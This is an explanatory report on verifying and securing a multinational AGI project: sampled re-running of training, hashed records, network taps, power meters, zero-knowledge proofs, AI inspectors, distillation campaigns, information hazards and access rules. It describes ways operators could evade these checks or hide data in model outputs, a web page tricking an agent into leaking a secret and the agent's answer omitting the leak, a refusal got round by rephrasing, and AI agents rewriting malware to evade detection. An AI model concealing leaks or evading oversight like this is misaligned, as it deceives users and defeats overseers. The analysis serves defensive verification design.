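|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| B | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 850 |

If the warhead were genuine, every detector would show about 1,000 hits, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the warhead's shape. Real counts vary at random, so the host would also vary the hits it adds to keep the noise from revealing anything.

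The host could cheat by choosing the added hits to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host would prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors would toss a coin to decide which set went behind the template warhead and which behind the object under test. A host that tailored one set to a fake would have a 50% chance of passing one round and about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten. A Princeton group later demonstrated the method on metal cubes.

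A joint project could not copy the warhead check directly, because that check compares two objects that should be identical, and there is no second AGI that every member accepts as honest. Inspectors could instead have parts of the training repeated to look for tampering, as auditors might, but without seeing the training records.

### One check on a training run

The check starts with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file (typically 32 bytes) that could also protect the project's training record. Nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash, so an operator that hands over a hash cannot later swap the file unnoticed. If the file is short, the operator should add a random number before hashing it. Otherwise, an inspector could discover the contents by hashing every likely version until one matched.

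Applying Cankaya's design to training would roughly mean that inspectors supplied by the other founders inspect the project's operator.

1. During training, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the data, code and settings for the steps in between. It sends the inspectors only the hashes.
2. The inspectors later choose some of these segments at random and send the list through a one-way link.
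3. The operator copies the records of those segments into a small, isolated group of computers in its own building, which check that the records match the hashes.
4. The computers load the weights from the start of each segment, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the weights saved at the end.
5. If the computers agree with one another, they report a match or a mismatch, and nothing else leaves the room.

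The order matters because an operator that knew the choice in advance could prepare honest records for only those segments. The operator can hand over a single hash instead of one for every file by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one remains. To open one of a million records, it shows that record and 20 hashes. As *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains, this proves what was at one position in the list without revealing the other entries.

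Cankaya would use at least three sets of computers built from different parts, with one set trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. The fast AI chips that repeat the training would not need to be trustworthy. A simpler computer would send them the starting weights and the data but not the expected answer, so a hacked chip could not copy it.

Nine founders might want nine sets instead of three. Each extra set would handle unencrypted secrets and add false alarms. If every set made an error in 0.1% of checks, about 0.3% of checks would stall with three sets and 0.9% with nine.

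The odds are the same as for finding altered chips in a shipment. If the operator altered 1% of the segments, 300 random checks would find at least one altered segment about 95% of the time. If the operator altered only 0.1%, 300 checks would find one 26% of the time, and inspectors would need 3,000 checks to reach 95%. For a given altered share, the number of checks needed does not grow with the length of the training run.

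The resources needed depend on how long each segment is. The table is again based on an assumed run of 500,000 steps and two terabytes per saved copy of the weights.

| Steps in a segment | Number of segments | Storage | Training repeated by 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 terabytes | 60% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 terabytes | 6% |
| 10 | 50,000 | 100,000 terabytes | 0.6% |

Cankaya thinks states and companies will accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, so short segments are worth the storage. Actual storage needs would be a few times larger, because resuming training also requires running averages that the training software keeps.

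A single altered segment out of 50,000 would almost certainly escape 300 checks, and that one segment might be enough to slip in a few hundred poisoned documents.

### Inexact results, false records and hidden chips

Two computers can get different results from the same training step even if neither operator cheats. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would calculate 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. In training, thousands of chips add billions of numbers in varying orders, and the differences can grow as training continues.

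Inspectors could accept small differences between the original and repeated results, but an operator could then hide changes within the tolerance. Cankaya prefers to reproduce the calculation exactly, which would require the operator to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has shown that this works when a small trained model answers questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also published software that gives identical results with, by its own account, little loss of speed. Exactly repeating a full training run across many thousands of chips is harder, and nobody has publicly demonstrated it for a leading model.

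An operator could keep accurate records of an honest training run and then put a different model into service. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify that the model tested was the one in use. Inspectors of a joint project would need to compare the hash of the final weights with the hash of the weights in the enclave, and repeat the comparison after every update. An operator might also write data or code to mislead a partial re-run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

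Even perfect records cover only the computing the operator declares. To find undeclared work, the inspectors would have to count the chips, add up the time the declared work should have taken, and ask what the chips did the rest of the time. They would also need to know that the operator had no chips elsewhere.

### Six more tools

| Tool | What it can prove | What it may leak | Readiness | Whom the parties must trust |
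|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested chips | Which program ran on which chip | Little, unless someone breaks into the chip | On sale, but not secure against states | The chip maker and its government |
| Network taps | That traffic matches the declared work | Hashes and perhaps the volume of traffic | Designed, but not tested in hardware | Their own devices and the guards |
| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | When the machines are busy | Meters exist, but give weak evidence alone | Whoever installs and guards them |
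| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a calculation gave the stated result | Almost nothing else | Usable for samples from mid-sized models | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Secure rooms for people | Anything an expert can judge | Whatever reviewers remember | Available now | The reviewers |
| AI inspectors with erased memory | Answers to agreed questions | The answers | Prototypes | The inspector's developer and its hardware |

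Attested chips are the most convenient of these, since they can report a model's hash both when inspectors test it and when members use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that such chips could run tests approved by both sides without revealing the model to one side or the tests to the other. It warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. A joint project would also depend on the chip maker's root key, which a government could misuse.

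Network taps avoid the need for a chip that everyone trusts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design in which the inspectors' device hashes everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The device sends the hashes out through a splitter that gives the operator an identical copy. The splitter is made of two fused strands of glass, so it is far easier to inspect than a processor. The operator calculates the same hashes and can see that the device sent nothing more.

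The tap must also stop the operator from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. It releases data packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message. It also replaces certain technical labels with random numbers, which the two sides generate together so that neither can choose them.

The model's answers are harder to check, because an operator could hide data in its choice of words. If inspectors re-run the model to check its answers but tolerate rounding differences, each token can still carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A centre with 200,000 busy chips could then leak one terabyte in under three days. The slow connections proposed for weight enclaves would greatly slow such a leak. At 10 kilobytes (about 2,500 tokens) a second, hiding two terabytes in the answers would take about 2,000 years.

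Sensors near the chips measure physical effects such as power use, so they do not depend on the operator's software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect, tamper-proof power meter could miss. Such a meter can miss work because the energy used by one operation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

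Suppose the operator declares 100 units of work, and honest work could use anywhere from 6 to 10 joules a unit. If it does the work for 6 joules, it can spend another 400 joules before the total looks suspicious. At 4 joules a unit, that would pay for another 100 units of hidden work. In general, the energy budget allows hidden work of up to

[(*r*_high − *r*_low)*C* + Δ*E*] / *r*_hidden,

where *C* is the declared work, *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest energy it could use per unit, *r*_hidden is the lowest energy per unit of hidden work, and Δ*E* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

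Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case the power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. When inspectors could impose the tightest restrictions, such as re-running the declared work at the same chip settings, the figure fell to 0.059. In a centre with 100,000 chips, this would still be enough to hide the work of 5,900. Power meters are therefore useful alongside sampled re-running, but they are a poor replacement for it.

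With zero-knowledge proofs, no inspector's machine would need to handle the secrets. The operator turns a calculation into equations and encodes all the intermediate results as a long curve, similar to the one in Shamir's scheme for sharing a key. The curve satisfies a known equation everywhere if every step is correct, but a single wrong step makes the equation fail at nearly every point, because two different curves of this kind can cross only a limited number of times. The inspector therefore checks only a few random points, and the operator mixes random numbers into the curve so that those points don't reveal the weights.

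*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of proof. A proof of inference shows that a particular model, identified by its hash, produced a given answer. A proof of training shows that the operator carried out every update on the declared data. An audit proof establishes some property of the training without covering every calculation. For example, it can show that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor, and the work required does not depend on how long the training took.

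The main obstacle is speed. Cankaya cites a system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 300 proofs would take about 67 hours on one chip or 40 minutes on 100. This is practical for random samples, though a much larger model would take longer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that the approach can extend to the training of leading models. Cankaya treats the approach as a backup until the technology matures.

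These proofs also cover less than their name suggests. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass a proof of inference using few resources. An error in the proof software can let an operator prove something false without anyone noticing. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* describes known limits on short proofs for calculations that rely on answers from an outside source, even when nothing has to stay secret. These limits could matter for an AGI that consults people and databases as it works.

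Secure rooms are the oldest of these tools. Reviewers leave their phones outside, read code on a computer with no network connection and take out only approved notes. From 2010, the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearances examined its source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because reviewers could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. A joint project would also need to confirm that the code its reviewers read matches the program running in the weight enclave. Secure rooms protect weights better than ideas, because reviewers can remember a training method after they leave.

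An AI inspector's memory can be erased after it has read secret files. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI agent in protected hardware that reads private files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". To show that the machine has kept nothing, its operator could fill its memory with random data and answer timed questions about randomly chosen positions. If the data takes up all the space, no secrets can remain. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives.

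The founding countries could seriously dispute who supplies the AI inspector. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) warns that the inspected party can manipulate its data to mislead the AI, and that whoever selects the AI model can pick one that secretly leaks private information through its verdicts. If the United States supplied the inspector, the other founders would fear that it could be misled. If Germany supplied it, the Americans would fear leaks. Each side could run its own inspector and release a verdict only when the two agreed, although two AI systems will sometimes disagree about matters of judgement.

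AI systems also judge the security of their surroundings poorly. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested ten models in a simulated negotiation inside protected hardware. All ten disclosed less when the hardware failed its security check, but they reacted inconsistently when it passed. Simply telling them the setting was confidential made them disclose more. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes recording every outgoing message before an agent sends it. In a demonstration, a web page tricked an agent into revealing a user's secret, and the agent's final answer did not mention the leak. The record would let the user discover the leak, but only after it had happened.

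### Combining the tools

Two large surveys from July 2025 examine how compliance could be checked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on 18 expert interviews and starts with the methods, describing six largely independent layers: features built into chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts with the agreements that states might consider and examines whether others could tell if a state was complying. Both propose hashing the traffic of AI data centres so that inspectors could check it later, and neither relies on one perfect device.

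The first survey finds that states could eventually verify compliance, but that someone could probably get around the three technical layers until research has advanced considerably. States could start using the other three sooner. How well those work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever ordered it.

A joint project would have an advantage with these human layers because its staff would come from several countries. Suppose a secret change required the help of five engineers from other member states, and each had an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one would report it is 67%. An operator could reduce that chance by giving sensitive work only to its own citizens, so staffing rules would be part of the verification system.

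In their earlier survey, Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that all sides trust with secret workloads "a tall order", but point out that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Rival states would resist such access, whereas members of a joint project would jointly own the buildings and could write permanent access into the treaty.

### Many small answers can reveal a secret

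A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but inspectors can ask many questions. A 32-byte encryption key has 256 bits, so 256 well-chosen questions would reveal it. Finding a quantity can take fewer questions. If inspectors know only that a training run lasted between one and 1,024 hours, they can ask whether it took more than 512 hours, then halve the remaining range each time. Ten answers give them the exact number of hours.

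*Agentic Witnessing* limits the number of questions so that a hostile inspector can extract at most about 80 bits per session, the most that 40 questions with four possible answers each could reveal. This protects the weights very well, since extracting two terabytes would take 200 billion sessions, but it protects other secrets much less. Four sessions would be enough to extract the key, and 20 yes-or-no answers can identify one training method among a million candidates.

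If nine founders each had a separate 80-bit limit, they could pool their answers and get 720 bits. The project would therefore need one shared limit, and the founders would have to agree on how to use it.

The wording of the questions also matters, because an answer reveals little if everybody could already predict it. If the operator is honest, the answer to "Did the run stay under the agreed limit?" is always yes, while the answer to "Did the run last more than 512 hours?" gives inspectors new information. If inspectors think there is a 1% chance of a "no" to the first question, the answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, so an 80-bit limit could cover about 1,000 such questions. The treaty could list the permitted questions and let inspectors choose only which records to apply them to. The operator could also release a single verdict for 300 checks instead of 300 separate ones.

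Failures can carry information too. A malicious device might give a wrong result whenever a certain bit of the secret was 1, and the inspectors would learn the bit from the interruption. Cankaya would set a maximum number of such faults and investigate any device that exceeded it. *FlashProve-Next* sets a target for an honest service of at most about one failed proof per million answers, and requires that failures not depend on anything secret. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) found a similar problem when one AI questions another. Even accurate transcripts can gradually disclose hidden information, partly through exchanges that end early. Shorter exchanges or less precise answers might help, but they could make the verdict less reliable.

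Measurements of such leaks are still rare. Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He cautions that this does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. Limiting inspectors' questions also does not stop them from combining the answers with outside sources.

### Decisions that remain political

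A device can only test a rule that someone has written precisely. It can confirm that a run used fewer than 10^27 operations, but the members must decide whether that limit makes anyone safer. It would be much harder to write a test for whether the AGI treats all members fairly.

Daley points out that a good protocol can limit what it reveals, but governments must still decide how much remaining risk to accept. If 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching a particular violation, they have a 5% chance of missing it. Canada might accept that risk and Japan might not, even if both have the mathematics right.

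Members also have to decide who receives the evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its technical body pass everything it collects to the United States and China, which would each verify compliance themselves. This might reassure the two governments most able to break the agreement, but it would also give them the other members' secrets. A joint project that used pass-or-fail devices would spread less information, but every government would have to accept verdicts it could not fully examine.

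Finally, somebody has to interpret a mismatch. If hardware faults spoiled one check in 100,000, a million checks a year would produce about ten mismatches without any cheating. Cankaya warns that a cheat could pass off a violation as a malfunction, while inspectors who treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Members could agree on a series of increasingly close examinations, from a second re-run on different machines to a human review of the records. The human review would reveal some of the secrets the earlier stages had protected, so even an operator that had done nothing wrong might refuse it.

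## How could the system's outputs be copied or misused?

An AGI has to answer questions to be useful, so its answers leave the project's facilities no matter how well the project guards the weights. Someone can train another model on those answers. A member country can also use them to spy on its partners, design a weapon, or profit from a discovery before the others learn of it.

### Learning from the answers

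Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to copy its abilities. The copier sends the teacher many questions and saves the answers. At each point in a saved answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training software then applies a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher wrote. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%. Reducing the total penalty over billions of words makes the student write, and to some extent reason, like the teacher.

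A copier can train another model to imitate the system using its outputs, and needs only an account to collect them. This doesn't require the system's weights, because the new model has its own, which may be fewer and arranged differently. The imitation is usually weaker than the original.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models, training smaller, cheaper ones on their outputs, but they object when rivals do this without permission. Rivals particularly want the large model's step-by-step reasoning, because a worked solution to a maths problem teaches the smaller model more than the answer alone. Leading American companies therefore show users only a summary of that reasoning.

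### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude. It reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that they had exchanged over 16 million questions and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' questions with those of ordinary customers.

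A single question from such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts, all aimed at the same few abilities. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic later reported higher numbers. In a June letter, it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave much higher counts for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

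| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

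The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and kept the exchanges as training data.

These figures come from Anthropic, a competitor that supports restrictions on chip sales to China, and outsiders cannot check them. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study by an American think tank, describes the earlier counts as allegations by the provider. But on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

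The US government went further in a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

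China's foreign ministry called the US accusations unfounded, and the four companies that the Associated Press contacted did not immediately comment (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)). China's commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to act against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

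The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July and which came close to the best American models. American officials say Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable had also been available for a few days in June, which Xian did not mention, and a company can add copied data late in training. Still, Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently by Zhipu.

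### How much ability the answers carry

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, which could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens of examples in one such stage. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

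Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its answers, a method called distillation. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a maths test, close to R1's 97.3%, but 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. One with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 83.9% in maths, but only 33.8% in science, where guessing would give 25%. A narrow skill evidently passes to a small model much more easily than broad knowledge does. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a given ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

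A model trained on another model's outputs also needs practice. The best models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Lambert points out that companies copying a model must pay for this practice themselves. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps, but that Chinese companies would not slow down much without it. When K3 came out, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that copying had contributed at most a little to the model.

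The September counts weaken these judgements somewhat, because they are later and more than ten times as high as February's. If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, the total would be roughly two to five trillion, although some of those tokens were for grading answers and cleaning data. Even so, the evidence is more consistent with copying being a large saving for Chinese developers than with the agencies' claim that it is the core of Chinese development. A country with few chips could not reach an AGI through distillation, but a country that was already close could use it to save a lot of time and money.

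### Defences and their cost to honest users

A provider can disguise its answers, withhold part of them or limit who gets them. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine defences of the first two kinds and proposed two measures for comparing them:

distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defence ÷ student's score without it

distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence ÷ teacher's score without it)

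A good defence makes both numbers small, because the student learns little and honest users lose little. If a defence cut the teacher's score from 90 to 81, for example, the loss to honest users would be 0.1, or a tenth of the original score.

Jiang had a 14-billion-parameter model answer 10,000 prompts and trained a smaller "student" model on the answers. Rewording the answers before training did not weaken the student, which sometimes did slightly better. Replacing up to 30% of them with wrong answers made the student somewhat worse at conversation but hardly affected its maths or programming. Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, cutting the student's maths score from 67.8% to 31.4%, though its programming did not suffer. Removing the reasoning would also make answers harder for users to check, because they would see only the final result.

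Jiang's copier stopped after distillation, but a serious copier would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) added that stage. It tested a defence that slightly distorts the teacher's answers to make them bad training material. When the distortion cut the teacher's own performance by 10% or 30%, the student did worse at first but almost caught up after reinforcement learning. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for paying customers.

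The researchers then tried to defeat the defence that companies use, which is to show only summaries of the reasoning. A weak model expanded each summary into a plausible full solution, and a student model trained on these solutions. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well as a student trained on the original reasoning. The experiments used small student models and only maths problems, so the results may not carry over to an AGI, but they suggest that another model could learn from any answer detailed enough for a scientist to check.

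Limits on use may work better. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon et al., 2026) evaluates defences by how many questions the copier can ask and how many different prompts it has. Quotas and account checks reduce the number of questions, and barely inconvenience most users if the quota is well above what they need. Anthropic now also asks users it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

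The three US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. This is risky because most suspects may be innocent. If 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 copiers and 999 honest users. The practice would be riskier still in a joint project, where the members' auditors would be checking whether the AGI quietly gave any member worse answers. If they found such sabotage, the operator could describe it as a defence against copying.

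### When the copier is a member

A country that helped found the joint project would have a legal right to query the AGI, whereas Chinese companies needed fake accounts and resellers to query Claude. Its civil servants would produce useful training data by using the AGI at work. If 100,000 officials each received 10,000 tokens a day, their government could save a billion tokens daily.

Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens were enough to distil R1. That is 16 gigabytes of text, less than a hundredth of the two terabytes assumed for the AGI's weights. A connection limited to 10 kilobytes a second would take six years to send the weights but less than three weeks to send this much text. A founder with a ninth of that capacity could send the text in about five and a half months. Distilling an AGI might require far more examples than distilling R1, but a limit designed to protect the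 weights gives much less protection against copying the system through its answers.

The treaty could forbid members to train on the AGI's outputs, but the other members could hardly tell what a government did with its own files. Alternatively, the project could distil the AGI into a smaller model and give it to every member for everyday work. This would reduce the temptation to copy, let the project test the smaller model before sharing it, and save the AGI's limited connection for hard questions. But each member would then hold weights that it could lose or alter.

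A secret copy would not have undergone such tests, and it would gain the teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even if few of the copied exchanges concern those subjects, because general reasoning helps in those subjects too. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds that Chinese institutions already use, or propose to use, distilled models for surveillance, military operations and cyber operations.

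### True information that can do harm

Some answers are dangerous even if nobody trains a model on them. In 2011, Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A correct recipe for a nerve agent poses this risk. So does a description of a flaw in the encryption that protects bank transfers, although the banks need that description to fix the flaw.

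In 2026 AI began to produce information of this kind. HAWK was a digital signature method, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

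Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 would therefore make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody was using HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack without endangering anyone's messages. The price is still worrying because many criminal groups could afford it if they had access to a similar model.

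The next results were closer to systems in use. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. For a problem of size 1,024, a typical exponential formula, 2^*n*, gives 2^1024 steps, while a typical quasi-polynomial one, *n*^(log₂ *n*), gives 2^100, which is still far too many for any computer. Whether such an attack matters in practice depends on its exact formula and on which systems it covers.

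Outside experts had to assess the attack quickly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve, but it advised organisations to keep moving to these standards because older methods are vulnerable to quantum attack. On 3 December, NIST, which issues the standards, said it remained confident in them.

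Britain's cybersecurity agency said separate, unpublished discoveries had been made about cryptography now in use. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), these discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Some governments evidently know details that the other users of the same cryptography do not.

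### Who should learn of a shared flaw first?

A joint project would face this problem whenever its AGI found a flaw in something all the members used. The first party to learn of the flaw could fix its own systems and read everyone else's messages until they fixed theirs. In MacAskill's plan, that party would normally be the American operator.

Governments have misjudged the risk of keeping a software flaw secret before. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying for years before telling Microsoft. Hackers published the NSA's tool in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. In May, someone used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which hit computers without the fix around the world and forced hospitals in Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, to cancel thousands of appointments.

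Telling all nine founders about a flaw at once would be fairer, but it would also give nine intelligence services a working attack. It would be better to send the details to a small repair team from several countries and to the people who maintain the affected software. The founders would immediately receive the flaw's severity, a deadline for full disclosure and a hash of the finding to check the full report against later. Some members of the repair team might still tell their governments. Rotating members and forbidding them to work alone would help a little.

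The operator could also hide a discovery completely, so the AGI should send the notice itself, through software the founders have approved. A user could try to avoid triggering the notice by asking for the attack in harmless-looking pieces.

The deadline is difficult to set because changing the cryptography in banks, passports and satellites takes years, and the flaw may not stay secret that long. In July, Lambert put the gap between the leading closed models and the best open ones at three to five months. If the AGI found a flaw today, a criminal with an ordinary open model might find it next spring. The project could reasonably keep the method of attack secret for some months, but it should tell users much sooner which systems to replace. Countries outside the project use the same cryptography and would need that warning too.

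### Misuse by members

Spying is the most likely misuse, because governments already use commercial AI for it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude. The September 2026 report describes another group, whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

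Allies also spy on one another. In 2013 German media reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. If both countries joined a shared AGI project, their intelligence agencies could use the same system against each other, and each government would help pay for the other's spying.

Weapons work is harder to recognise. One Claude user wrote a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a laboratory associated with a state. The plan was to identify a gene that helps the virus evade the immune system and show that removing it makes the virus less harmful. The same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. Anthropic's filters did not block the work, and Anthropic says they cannot reliably detect a user's intentions in such technical fields.

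AI can do repressive work that a government would otherwise have to hire people to do. According to Anthropic, one consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks. In China, a single office used AI to produce thousands of investigations of religious figures a month, which had once taken many teams. Claude refused one Chinese request for a report on potential troublemakers, but the user rephrased it and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

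Anthropic could ban these accounts because they had broken its rules. A joint project would have more trouble doing so, since the user might be a founding country's interior ministry acting within its own law. Governments might disagree about whether a particular use was policing or persecution, so the treaty would have to say which uses it forbade.

Finally, a member could exploit a discovery before the others knew of it. If the AGI designed a much cheaper battery, a finance ministry that heard first could tell its state investment fund to sell lithium. If it found a way to track submarines, a navy could use the method for months before its partners moved their submarines. Until 2017, British ministers and officials could see economic statistics up to 24 hours early. The statistics office ended early access after press reports that, before the figures appeared, the pound tended to move in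 the direction they would justify. A joint project could release important results to all members at a fixed time, but the people who asked the question would already know the answer.

### Four rules for access

| Rule | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | No member falls behind the others | The least careful member can use the most dangerous abilities |
| Graded access | Few people can use those abilities | Whoever sets the grades gains power over the rest |
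| Approval by use | Reviewers can consider the purpose | Applicants must reveal their plans and wait |
| Ban on military use | Members are less likely to arm against each other | Much civilian research also has military uses |

Equal access would suit joint ownership, and there is little reason to limit it for ordinary work. It becomes dangerous when a single user could do great harm, because giving nine governments full access creates nine sets of officials who need vetting and could be bribed or deceived.

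The best evidence on graded access comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Nine weeks later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The restriction therefore had a reasonable basis, although nobody has shown how much damage it prevented.

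Both restrictions seem to have discouraged copiers. Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos models, and that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected. A joint project should therefore apply its limits to its older models too. A short list of approved users also does not guarantee that only they have access. On Glasswing's first day, outsiders got into Mythos through a contractor.

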